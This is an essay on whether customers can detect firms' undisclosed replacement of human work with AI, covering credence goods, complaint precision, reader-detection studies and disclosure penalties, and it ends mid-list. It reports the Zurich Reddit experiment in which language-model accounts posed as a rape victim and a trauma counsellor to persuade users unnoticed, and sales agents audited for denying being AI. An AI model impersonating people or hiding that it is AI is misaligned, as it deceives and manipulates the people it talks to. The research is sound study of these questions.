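# Can Customers Notice When Firms Replace Human Work with AI, and Do Their Complaints Act as a Check?

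## How a hidden switch to AI can become visible through customers

Firms now use AI for a lot of work that customers assume a person does, such as answering support chats, writing books, teaching courses and preparing consultants' reports, and they often don't disclose it. Suppose a shopper writes to a retailer about a refund that hasn't arrived. Within seconds, the shopper gets a reply signed "Anna" that apologizes and promises payment in ten days. A language model wrote it, and no employee read it before it was sent. If the money comes, the shopper may never find out and may not care. But if it doesn't, the shopper writes again, gets the same paragraph, and starts to wonder whether Anna is a person.

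AI substitution means using AI to do work that people did before, or that the customer assumes a person does. It is undisclosed when the firm does not tell the customer before or during the purchase or service. Customers are often the only people outside the firm who see the results every day, so they are obvious candidates for informal overseers. It is less clear whether their ratings, complaints and departures carry reliable information, because that depends on several steps succeeding in sequence.

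### From change to response

The switch first has to change the quality or style of the work. The customer then has to notice that something is different or worse, whatever they think the cause is. Next, the customer has to attribute the change to AI, rightly or wrongly, rather than to something else, such as a bad day at the call centre. After that, the customer has to complain or leave. Finally, someone able to act (a manager, an online marketplace, a regulator) has to receive the signal and understand it.

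Customers drop out at each step, and the losses compound. If one customer in ten notices a problem and one in five of those blames AI, only one in fifty has reason to complain about AI, and even they may not do so. The steps can also happen in a different order. After a firm announces its switch or a journalist reveals it, customers can blame AI for faults they hadn't noticed before, or start looking for faults.

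It also matters whether the customer has detected worse quality, AI authorship or deception, because any of these can occur without the others. A retailer that halves its human support team gives worse service without using AI. A chat window labeled "automated assistant" that settles a refund in a minute uses AI without worsening the service or misleading anyone. A publisher that sells a ghostwriter's book under an invented author's name deceives its readers, though a person wrote the whole book and may have written it well.

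Customer complaints are better evidence for some claims than for others. A shopper knows better than anyone that a refund is missing, but can only infer that a model wrote the reply. Establishing deception requires knowing both what the firm led customers to believe and what it actually did, and the evidence of what it did is usually in the firm's own records.

### What a buyer can judge

How likely customers are to notice depends on what they are buying. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspecting a product before buying it, from experience qualities, which a buyer cannot. His later article *Advertising as Information* gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an experience quality. For experience qualities, the buyer's main power is deciding whether to buy the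 brand again.

Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a further category in 1973, the credence good, which is a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Repairs are the standard example. Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that the customer can typically tell afterwards whether the service solved the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) describe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* a car whose motor only needs adjusting. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine instead, the car runs and the owner does not notice the difference. Darby and Karni argued that sellers in competitive markets for such goods persistently tend to prescribe more service than the customer needs. Chiu and Karni showed that their model, with two competing repair shops,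 has no equilibrium without fraud.

Hidden AI substitution looks more like overcharging, another abuse that Dulleck and Kerschbamer analyse, than like the needless engine. In overcharging, the customer needs and receives a cheap treatment but pays for an expensive one. A client who pays a consultant's day rate for a report that a model drafted in minutes is in roughly that position, provided the report meets the client's needs. If the report contains an error that a human expert would have caught, the client has a worse problem, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call undertreatment, because the client needed the expensive service and received the cheap one.

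A common piece of advice for dealing with mechanics is to ask them to leave the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who can read the damage may learn whether the repair was needed. The nearest equivalent for AI is production evidence, a concrete trace of AI in the product, such as a pasted chatbot reply, an invented author or a made-up reference. The comparison is imperfect because a garage customer can ask for the part, whereas production evidence mostly turns up because somebody was careless.

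The term "credence good" is used in two senses. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter trace two strands of research back to Darby and Karni. One concerns buyers who do not know what they need, like the car owner. The other concerns characteristics that normal use never reveals, and the usual example is whether food was farmed organically. AI authorship is a credence quality in this second sense, even where the product is otherwise an experience good. Readers can learn whether they enjoy a novel by reading it. Reading it may also raise suspicions about who wrote it, but does not establish whether those suspicions are correct.

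Repeat purchase is therefore only a weak check on a claim of human work. In Nelson's analysis, the prospect of repeat sales keeps a seller's claim truthful if buyers' belief in the claim does not raise the profit from first sales, or if the seller can make the claim true at no cost. The claim "a person wrote this" can easily fail both conditions. Buyers may value a thing more when they think a person made it. (The disclosure penalty is the fall in ratings, trust or purchases when people are told that AI made the same thing.) Making the claim true also means paying the person.

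### Right and wrong accusations

Customers who suspect AI will sometimes be wrong, and three easily confused measures describe how often. The hit rate is the share of AI-made items that people correctly call AI-made. The false alarm rate is the share of human-made items that people wrongly call AI-made. Precision is the share of items people call AI-made that actually are.

An experimenter who knows the origin of every item can measure the hit rate and the false alarm rate directly. Precision depends on something further, namely how common AI use is among the items people are judging. If *p* is the share of items that AI made, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

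precision = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In a hypothetical example, readers flag 80% of AI-made items and wrongly flag 20% of human-made ones. Their accusations are correct 80% of the time when AI made half of the items, but only 31% of the time when it made one in ten, because there are then nine human-made items to accuse wrongly for every AI-made one. A firm or regulator that sees only the accusations cannot work out what share are correct from the readers' skill alone.

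### Leaving, complaining and being heard

A dissatisfied customer can take their business elsewhere or try to get the firm to change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these exit and voice in a 1970 book. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled treating exit as generally costless unless the customer feels some loyalty, while voice typically takes time, effort and perhaps money. The essay *Models of Man and Models of Policy* adds that exit may not show what upset the customers, whereas voice gives a lot of information.

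Customers can therefore leave without knowing that AI caused the problem. The shopper who never got the refund can switch to another retailer without forming any view about Anna, and the first retailer still loses the sale. But the retailer can't tell from lower sales why the shopper left, because prices, competitors and the season also affect sales.

The loss may also be too small to change anything. Nelson wrote a firm's profit as

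(*P* − *AC*)*I* + (*P* − *AC*)*I* × *P*(*R*) − *A*,

where *P* is the price, *AC* the average cost of production, *I* the number of first sales, *P*(*R*) the probability that a first-time buyer returns and *A* the cost of advertising. A hidden switch to AI lowers *AC*, which widens the margin on every sale, and exit lowers *P*(*R*). Suppose, with invented figures, that the price is 10 and the switch cuts the cost from 8 to 6. If 80% of buyers used to return once, each first-time buyer brought in 3.6 before advertising. After the switch each brings in 4, even if nobody comes back. Real customers may return many times, and warn their friends, so the example flatters the firm. Still, a firm can see its customers leaving and rationally carry on.

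In a magazine extract from his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1994) described voice (customers' complaints) as "fatally weakened" when a firm's most quality-conscious customers leave. If those customers are also the ones most likely to recognise AI work, the remaining complaints will come from people less able to say what went wrong.

Voice works only if someone hears it. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) introduced the terms "police-patrol" and "fire-alarm" oversight for two ways the US Congress learns of problems in the agencies it supervises. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) quotes their definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress on its own initiative "examines a sample of executive-agency activities", looking for violations and discouraging them by its presence. Annual budget hearings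 are an example. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules, procedures and informal practices that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, accuse agencies and seek remedies. The manual's example is the 2014 scandal over waiting times at veterans' hospitals, when Congress investigated and legislated after CNN and the Department of Veterans Affairs' own inspector general had reported deaths among veterans on the waiting lists.

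Customers who complain about AI act as a fire alarm in this sense, though often without the system of procedures that McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind. The veterans' case also shows that such an alarm can depend heavily on people with access to evidence. An inspector general can demand records, while a shopper who is suspicious of Anna has only a chat transcript.

An overseer also has reason to doubt the alarm. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, pointed out that fire alarms come by definition from groups with a stake in the decision, so their reports are "not necessarily credible". In the model Bawn was commenting on, by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, a source can become credible by taking a costly action, by facing a penalty for lying (such as losing its reputation), or by being known to want what the overseer wants. Organised groups tend to have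 the expertise and the reputation, while unorganised ones must spend effort to learn what is going on and have no reputation to protect.

Individual customers are mostly unorganised. An angry post takes little effort, and an anonymous reviewer who wrongly accuses a firm of using AI seldom faces consequences. A formal complaint with documents takes more work and is more credible, but fewer people will make one. In the later essay, Hirschman listed cases in which theorists had underrated voice, including some where the burden of speaking up becomes a benefit. If people enjoy exposing a firm in public, more of them will speak up, but their willingness to do so will be weaker evidence that they are right.

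### An invented example

In a hypothetical market, every firm has 100,000 customers. At a firm that has secretly switched to AI, 10% of customers (10,000) notice a problem, 20% of those (2,000) blame AI, and 5% of those (100) complain about it. At a firm that still uses people, 5% of customers (5,000) notice a problem, 5% of those (250) blame AI, and 5% of those (12.5 on average) complain about it.

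If one firm in ten has switched, the other nine together produce 112.5 mistaken complaints for every 100 correct ones about the firm that switched, so precision is 100 / 212.5, or about 47%. A regulator who picked one complaint at random would be slightly more likely to pick a mistaken one than a correct one. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

| What changes | AI complaints at a firm that switched | AI complaints at a firm that did not | Share of AI complaints that are correct |
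|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting case) | 100 | 12.5 | 47% |
| Half of all firms have switched | 100 | 12.5 | 89% |
| One firm in a hundred has switched | 100 | 12.5 | 7% |
| At firms that did not switch, 20% of those who notice a problem blame AI | 100 | 50 | 18% |
| At firms that switched, only 5% of customers notice a problem | 50 | 12.5 | 31% |
| At all firms, 1% of those who blame AI complain | 20 | 2.5 | 47% |

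In the last row, a general reluctance to complain does not change precision, because it removes correct and mistaken complaints in the same proportion. But it cuts the volume by four fifths, and an overseer may then overlook the complaints altogether. By contrast, when general suspicion of AI leads customers everywhere to blame it for a fifth of the problems they notice, complaints multiply and most of the additional ones are wrong. If AI work were also no worse than human work, so that customers of both kinds of firm noticed problems equally often, precision would fall to 10%, the same as the share of firms that had switched. The complaints would then not help identify which firms those were.

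An overseer can spot a switch to AI more easily by counting complaints per firm than by reading them one at a time. In the starting case, one firm has 100 AI complaints and the other nine have around a dozen each, so the firm that switched stands out. Complaints that never mention AI help less with finding the switch. If customers who blame something else also complain at a rate of 5%, the firm that switched receives 500 complaints of all kinds, compared with 250 for a firm that didn't switch. That doubling can still help a manager see whether service has got worse, even if customers don't guess the cause.

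Even counting complaints by firm can mislead the overseer. A firm with human staff and very poor service would also receive 100 complaints about AI, all of them mistaken, if 20% of its customers noticed a problem, 10% of those blamed AI and 5% of those complained. The overseer would need production evidence or access to the firm's records to tell it apart from the firm that switched.

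## Can readers tell AI text from human text, asked or unasked?

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues asked 780 crowd workers whether a person or a machine had written various stories, news articles and recipes, some of which came from OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman also found accuracy near chance for job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. Readers relied on flawed cues, taking first-person pronouns, contractions or mentions of family as signs of a human author.

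### Ordinary readers, asked to judge

Later studies of ordinary readers mostly agree. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people through JudgeGPT, a website where participants read short pieces of news and move one slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human" and another to show whether they think the news is fake. Human and machine texts got almost the same average score for authorship, with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations (p = .38). Readers couldn't pick out text from any of the six models, and small models that anyone can download were about as hard to detect as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

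This result is weaker than the sample size suggests. AI wrote about 98% of the news items. If the judgments divided in the same way, fewer than 50 concerned human writing, which is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, because 1,054 participants judging at least five items each, as the paper describes, would have produced more than 5,000 judgments, well above the reported total. The comparison between models uses much more data, but all six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral) were old by 2026.

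*TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,943 usable judgments from 214 participants on 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. Participants were right about 59% of the time, with a slight tendency to call texts human. They did better with structured and factual formats than with more complex genres, and they barely improved with practice. Two automatic detectors reached 88% accuracy on the same texts. If AI wrote only one text in ten, and errors were equally common in both directions, about 45% of the texts such a detector flagged as AI would actually be AI, compared with about 14% for a reader who is right 59% of the time.

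Product reviews are closer to what customers read every day. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 British adults 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model, which had been told to include slang and the occasional typing error. Participants imagined they worked in Amazon's quality department and had to flag the fakes. They were right 50.8% of the time. They flagged 35.8% of the AI reviews and 34.2% of the human ones, so a flagged review was barely more likely to be AI-written than an unflagged one.

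The more stars a review gave, the more likely participants were to call it fake, whether AI or a person had written it. Their accuracy therefore rose with the star rating for AI reviews (a correlation of 0.75) and fell about as strongly for human ones (−0.72). Meng and colleagues call this a "scepticism bias" towards praise. A firm whose customers write many glowing reviews could attract this suspicion even if it used no AI.

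### Readers who use AI for writing

A few people who frequently used ChatGPT for writing did far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half of the articles came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote the other half from the titles and subtitles of those articles, so each AI article had a human counterpart on the same subject. For each article, the readers judged whether a human or an AI had written it, rated their confidence, highlighted the passages that influenced them, and explained their decision in a paragraph.

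The first round had 60 articles, with GPT-4o as the AI author. Five of the nine readers frequently used AI for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting, and their average hit rate was 92.7%, with a false alarm rate of 3.3%. The other four did not use language models, or used them only for other things. Their hit rate was 56.7% and their false alarm rate 52.5%, which means they accused human authors almost as often as machines. They were nearly as sure of themselves, with an average confidence of 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39 for the frequent users. (The summary table in the paper has slightly different false alarm rates, 4.0% and 51.7%.)

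If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 articles, a frequent user would flag about 93 of the AI articles and about 30 of the 900 human ones, so about 76% of the flags would be correct. An infrequent user would flag about 57 AI articles and more than 470 human ones, so about 11% of the flags would be correct, compared with 10% for someone who flagged articles at random.

The frequent users looked for words that AI overuses, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic conclusions and a lack of originality. The infrequent users treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. They treated a neutral tone the same way, which led to many false alarms in a set of newspaper and magazine articles. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite was true.

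Only the five frequent users went on to four further rounds, which used text from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased GPT-4o text, text from OpenAI's o1-pro, and o1-pro text written with instructions to sound human. Russell and colleagues found that the majority verdict of the five was right for all but one of the 300 articles, with no false alarms. Because only 150 of those articles were human-written, the true false alarm rate of such a panel could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, if AI wrote one article in ten, about 85% of the articles the panel flagged would be AI-written, which would still be very good.

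But a customer usually reads alone, and individual readers were less reliable than the panel. One of the five caught 93.3% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but then only 16.7% of the plain o1-pro articles and none of the o1-pro articles written to sound human. This reader relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. Another, who relied heavily on vocabulary typical of AI and had never used Claude, missed a fifth of the Claude articles and mislabeled 30% of the human articles in the same round as AI.

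| Readers and texts | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision if AI wrote 10% of texts | Precision if AI wrote 50% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five frequent users, GPT-4o articles (Russell and colleagues) | 92.7% | 3.3% | 76% | 97% |
| Four infrequent users, same articles (Russell and colleagues) | 56.7% | 52.5% | 11% | 52% |
| One frequent user, Claude articles (Russell and colleagues) | 80.0% | 30.0% | 23% | 73% |
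| One frequent user, o1-pro articles written to sound human (Russell and colleagues) | 90.0% | 23.3% | 30% | 79% |
| 288 British adults, product reviews (Meng and colleagues) | 35.8% | 34.2% | 10% | 51% |

The fourth row shows a reader whose false alarm rate was only 3.3% in the first round. With more false alarms, the reader's precision would fall to 30% at the lower level of AI use, even though the hit rate hardly changed.

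The way the researchers recruited the frequent users also limits what their success shows. Russell and colleagues started with five readers of mixed backgrounds, one of whom did almost perfectly, and then looked for four more who resembled that person. All four did well too, so the first reader's result wasn't just luck, but five selected freelancers can't show how common the skill is among people who write with AI. All the models date from 2024, and one reader's failure on o1-pro suggests that a cue can stop working when a new model comes out.

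*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) provides some support from other languages. Its 19 annotators, students and researchers with a background in language technology, averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. In most of the tests, however, they saw a human text and an AI text side by side and had to say which was which. This is easier than judging a text on its own, and customers rarely have a human version of the same email or report to compare. In the two tests with single texts, accuracy was 80% for Russian academic summaries and 50.1% for tweets in Arabic dialects.

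The same annotators were about evenly split between preferring the human text and the AI text, and they tended to favour the AI text when they couldn't clearly tell which was which. So even a reader who is good at recognising AI text may have no complaint about its quality.

### Whether experience teaches the skill

The frequent users might have learned to recognise AI text by working with it, or they might have been unusually attentive readers to begin with. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested learning more directly, with 254 native Czech speakers. The researchers gave GPT-4o the opening of a human text and asked it to continue in the same style. For each of 17 pairs, participants saw about 100 words of the AI continuation next to about 100 words of the real one and had to say which a person had written. A randomly chosen group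 learned the right answer after every pair, while the others got their results only at the end.

Participants without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and those with feedback 65.1%. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group didn't improve. Participants would probably do worse with single texts. In a standard model of such judgments, a reader who is right 65% of the time with pairs would be right about 61% of the time with single texts.

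Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Participants who never learned the answers did worst when they were most certain, and were then wrong more often than right. One reason was that participants tended to assume the more readable passage was the human one, although they found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Several people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong. They seem to have noticed a real difference between the passages but confused which kind was AI.

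How often participants used language models did not predict their accuracy in either group. Meng and colleagues likewise found no link between familiarity with language models and success at spotting fake reviews. Both results seem to contradict Russell and colleagues' findings.

Part of the explanation may be that the studies defined experience differently. Milička and colleagues asked how often people used language models for any purpose. A student who asks a chatbot for recipes every day is a heavy user by that measure, but Russell and colleagues would have put that student in their low-scoring group. Someone who edits AI drafts for a living reads them closely, knows that a machine wrote them and has to decide what sounds wrong. This work may be closer than ordinary chatbot use to the feedback that helped the Czech participants.

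The texts also differed. Readers can see a vague, upbeat conclusion or a formulaic structure in a whole article, but may not see either in a 100-word excerpt or a product review of a few sentences. GPT-4o also had an author's own writing to imitate in the Czech study, but only a title, a subtitle and some instructions in the study by Russell and colleagues. A broad sample of readers can also include a few excellent detectors even if frequent AI users do no better on average.

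The kind of experience seems to matter more than the amount, though neither study tested this. To do so, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to edit AI text for several weeks and then compare them with a control group. Most customers are like the Czech participants who got no feedback. They seldom find out whether their suspicions are right, so they can rely on a bad rule for spotting AI for years.

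### When nobody raises the question

All of these participants knew that some of the texts might be AI-made and that they had to identify which ones were. A customer who opens an email usually wants other information, such as when a refund will arrive. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) examined what readers assume when nobody mentions AI.

Researchers asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you message from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, with light editing. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. They told one group that Alex had written the message without AI, a second that Alex had generated all of it with a chatbot, and a third that either was possible.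 The fourth group got no information about authorship, as in everyday life.

Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar standardised the ratings and averaged them into one score, where zero is roughly the average across all participants. The group that knew a chatbot had written the message gave Alex −0.94, compared with 0.39 from the group that believed Alex had written it. Every group in a given scenario read the same words, so this gap of 1.33 is a disclosure penalty.

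The gap also provides a way to estimate suspicion. Zhu and Molnar assume that a reader who is unsure about the author forms an impression somewhere between the two known cases, weighted by how likely each seems:

*I*<sub>U</sub> = *p*<sub>H</sub>*I*<sub>H</sub> + *p*<sub>AI</sub>*I*<sub>AI</sub>

Here *I*<sub>U</sub> is the impression under uncertainty, *I*<sub>H</sub> and *I*<sub>AI</sub> are the impressions when the reader knows that a person or an AI wrote the message, and *p*<sub>H</sub> and *p*<sub>AI</sub> are the probabilities the reader gives to each, which add up to 1. Solving for the probability of AI gives

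*p*<sub>AI</sub> = (*I*<sub>U</sub> − *I*<sub>H</sub>) / (*I*<sub>AI</sub> − *I*<sub>H</sub>).

The group that knew either was possible gave an average score of 0.13, so its implied suspicion is (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39), or about 19%. Zhu and Molnar made this calculation only for that group, but the formula also works for the readers who got no information. Their average was 0.43, slightly above the score for a known human author, which gives about −3%. A probability can't be negative, so the sensible reading is that they showed no suspicion. Allowing for sampling error in the difference between those two groups, the figure could be as high as about 6%.

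| What participants knew about the message | Average impression of Alex | Implied probability that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 | 0% by definition |
| Nothing | 0.43 | About zero (−3%) |
| Either was possible | 0.13 | 19% |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 | 100% by definition |

Participants knew that people use AI for their messages. On average, they estimated that 32% of Americans did so at least once a week, and 46% of participants had done so themselves in the previous two weeks. These figures don't show how many messages are written entirely by AI, because they include people who only had a chatbot tidy up a sentence or who used one for a single email. A suspicion of 19% may therefore be quite reasonable, though zero is harder to defend.

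The formula measures how far suspicion lowers a reader's opinion of the sender, so it may understate how suspicious the reader is. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people might give a sender the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation seems worse than being fooled. But ratings dropped from 0.43 to 0.13 when the researchers merely raised the possibility of AI, which suggests that many readers hadn't been thinking about it. Mentioning AI could also have created doubts that those readers would never have had in daily life.

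*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment, which Zhu and Molnar ran seven months later with 654 people. This time the texts included a social media post about an internship, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. Uninformed readers again assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as an author known to be human. Molnar wrote in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day were no more sceptical by default than people who never used it.

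Even frequent users who are very good at recognising AI text may not apply the skill to an ordinary email, because they don't think to ask who wrote it. If only one reader in twenty wondered who had written a text, a population as skilled as Russell's five frequent users would flag fewer than 5% of AI texts instead of 93%. Like a general reluctance to complain, this would leave precision unchanged, provided that what made readers wonder had nothing to do with the text. In practice, a strange phrase or an obvious error may make them wonder. Precision would improve if these were more common in AI text, and get worse if readers reacted to something like the enthusiasm of a five-star review.

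The experiments with Alex are limited evidence about customers. Participants judged an imaginary person's character and had nothing at stake. They may hold a friend's thank-you note to a different standard than a reply from a company's support desk, where many people already expect automation. They also read only one message, while a customer may exchange several and see the same paragraph twice.

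### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried something similar on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. According to their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025 with comments written by language models. They took some care to pass as ordinary users. The accounts waited at least ten minutes before replying, for example, and some replies used another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender and politics, based on that person's earlier posts.

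The researchers analysed 478 posts, leaving out those that had since disappeared. The AI comments earned a delta 17% of the time when the model was given only the post, and 18% when it was also given the personal details. A third version, trained on comments that had won deltas, earned one 9% of the time. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time. The AI accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

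The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". If they are right, people failed to notice AI over four months, even in a forum devoted to critiquing arguments. But this is the researchers' own claim, and they made it while the experiment was still running.

In April 2025, the forum's moderators told users in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that they had learned of the experiment the month before, when the researchers contacted them as part of a planned disclosure. They mentioned no earlier warnings from users. They listed some of the identities the accounts had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers who trusted these comments had therefore received false information about the author, whereas Zhu and Molnar's uninformed group had been told nothing about the author. The university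 gave the lead researcher a warning but stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

Some users may have suspected bots without the researchers knowing, for two reasons. First, Rule 3 of the forum apparently restricts such accusations in comments, since the moderators had to assure users that it would not stop them from discussing the fake accounts under this particular post. A user who suspected a bot therefore had a reason not to say so in public. Second, the researchers could read public replies but would not normally have seen private reports to the moderators.

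Reddit had also removed some of the accounts for violating its terms of service before the moderators went public. Thirteen were still active when the moderators published their list. The moderators did not explain which terms the removed accounts had broken. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the company as saying it did not know of the experiment until afterwards. Reddit may have removed the accounts for suspicious behaviour without connecting them to a study, or even to AI.

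Some users may therefore have suspected the accounts and kept quiet or reported them privately. The deltas are better evidence of what readers believed, because users award them deliberately to show that a comment changed their mind. About one in six comments in the two more successful versions earned a delta, and it seems unlikely that many of the people who awarded them thought they were talking to a machine.

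## Telling customers they are dealing with AI: sales calls, experiments and the EU rule

Customers who would not have guessed that AI was involved can still find out if the firm tells them. Several experiments have measured how people react to being told, and the results help explain why firms often don't tell them.

### Sales calls by people and by bots

In the best-known measurement, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and three colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a telephone sales call from a chatbot, a proficient human worker or an inexperienced one. The calls were highly structured, so the callers had little room to improvise.

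According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the study's publisher, the chatbots called customers of a financial services company. Some customers were told at the start of the conversation that the caller was a bot. Others were told after the conversation or after they had bought something, and some were never told.

Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%, leaving its sales at roughly 0.8 times those of an inexperienced worker. Calls with disclosed bots were also much shorter. The fall in purchases remained after the researchers accounted for people who hung up or did not respond.

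Luo and colleagues attributed the fall in purchases to customers' belief that the bot knew less and had less empathy than a person. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were also curt with it. Yet the same bot had matched proficient workers when customers didn't know what it was. A firm that treats sales as feedback on quality could therefore be misled, because sales can collapse after disclosure even if the AI does the job well.

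The effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before and among those who learned about the bot later. Later disclosure weakens the effect because customers form an impression of the caller before they know it is a bot. When customers were told only after buying, the disclosure could not affect the purchase.

The sales figures also give a rough idea of how many customers recognised the undisclosed bots. If one customer in five had recognised the bot and reacted like the customers who were told, sales would have been about 16% lower than if nobody had recognised it. Undisclosed bots sold about as much as proficient workers, so either few customers recognised them or the bots were good enough at selling to make up for those who did.

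### Newer bots and newer field experiments

Luo's bot followed a script, three years before ChatGPT appeared. Current voice agents can converse much more freely. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, examined agents that interview job applicants. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. More of them started the job and stayed in it, and those hired were no less productive. The agents ran more consistent interviews than people did, but still responded to what each applicant said. Customers who assume a bot knows little are therefore more likely to be wrong now than in 2019. Far more customers have also used AI themselves, which should make the penalty smaller if Luo's finding about experience still holds.

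AI callers don't match people at everything, however. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, and found AI substantially less effective than human callers. Handing the calls over to people six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. Still, a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later payments. A lender would struggle to see such a small difference in its ordinary accounts, because it shows up only when somebody compares similar borrowers who got different callers.

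More recent sales experiments provide less evidence of how much disclosure reduces sales, partly because the law has changed. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a randomised study of AI sales agents on commercial websites, both agents identified themselves as AI in the greeting and whenever a visitor asked. The researchers cite California's bot law and the EU's AI Act, which both require disclosure in some circumstances. Their results show how well an AI agent sells when it discloses that it is AI. To measure the effect of disclosure itself, they would have needed a comparison group of visitors who weren't told, as Luo had.

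The study also had a thorough system for catching bad conduct. Human auditors, who did not know which agent had produced a conversation, read a random sample from each agent and every conversation that an automated monitor or a visitor's complaint had flagged. This combines police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. Among other things, the auditors checked whether an agent had failed to admit to being AI when asked. A visitor who believed the agent's answer would have had no reason to report it.

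*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Lee, describes a large field experiment that did include an undisclosed version. It ran for nine months, ending in August 2025, with 152,634 users of a car-selling website in Asia. The site showed summaries of customer reviews and either labelled them as written by AI, labelled them as written by a human editor, or left them unlabelled. Half of the summaries were balanced and half were purely positive, which made six groups, and a seventh served as a control. The outcomes included appointments with dealers and purchases of cars, which cost about $62,000 on average. As the title indicates, the AI label backfired in at least some conditions. Disclosure can therefore still hurt a firm in the era of language models, even when the AI has only summarised what other customers wrote.

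### Penalties for people and for writing

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives some of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

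Trust still fell when the researchers tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. In EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann add that it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. They think people see AI use as less legitimate because it departs from the human effort they expect. Trust fell less among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but familiarity with AI and frequent use did not reduce the loss. In Luo's sales calls, by contrast, experience with AI did help. Perhaps experience changes what people think a machine can do, but they still believe a professor or designer owes them human effort.

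People also rate creative writing lower when they believe that an AI model wrote it or helped a person write it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports this effect in 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Participants saw such texts as less authentic, which appeared to explain the lower ratings. Researchers had little success in removing the effect.

In most of these experiments the texts came from ChatGPT, so the quality of AI writing could have affected the results. To rule this out, the researchers also used five short stories that had won a human writing competition between 2018 and 2022. They told some participants that an AI had written the story, others that a person had written it with AI, and the rest that a person had written it alone. The AI label lowered the story's appeal by 0.393 points on the researchers' scale, and the collaboration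 label lowered it by 0.390. Admitting to some use of AI may therefore hurt a story's appeal as much as admitting that AI wrote all of it, which gives writers a good reason not to disclose any use.

The researchers tried several remedies:

- Some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities.
- Others received factual information about the model, or a description that gave it a name, a gender and a picture.
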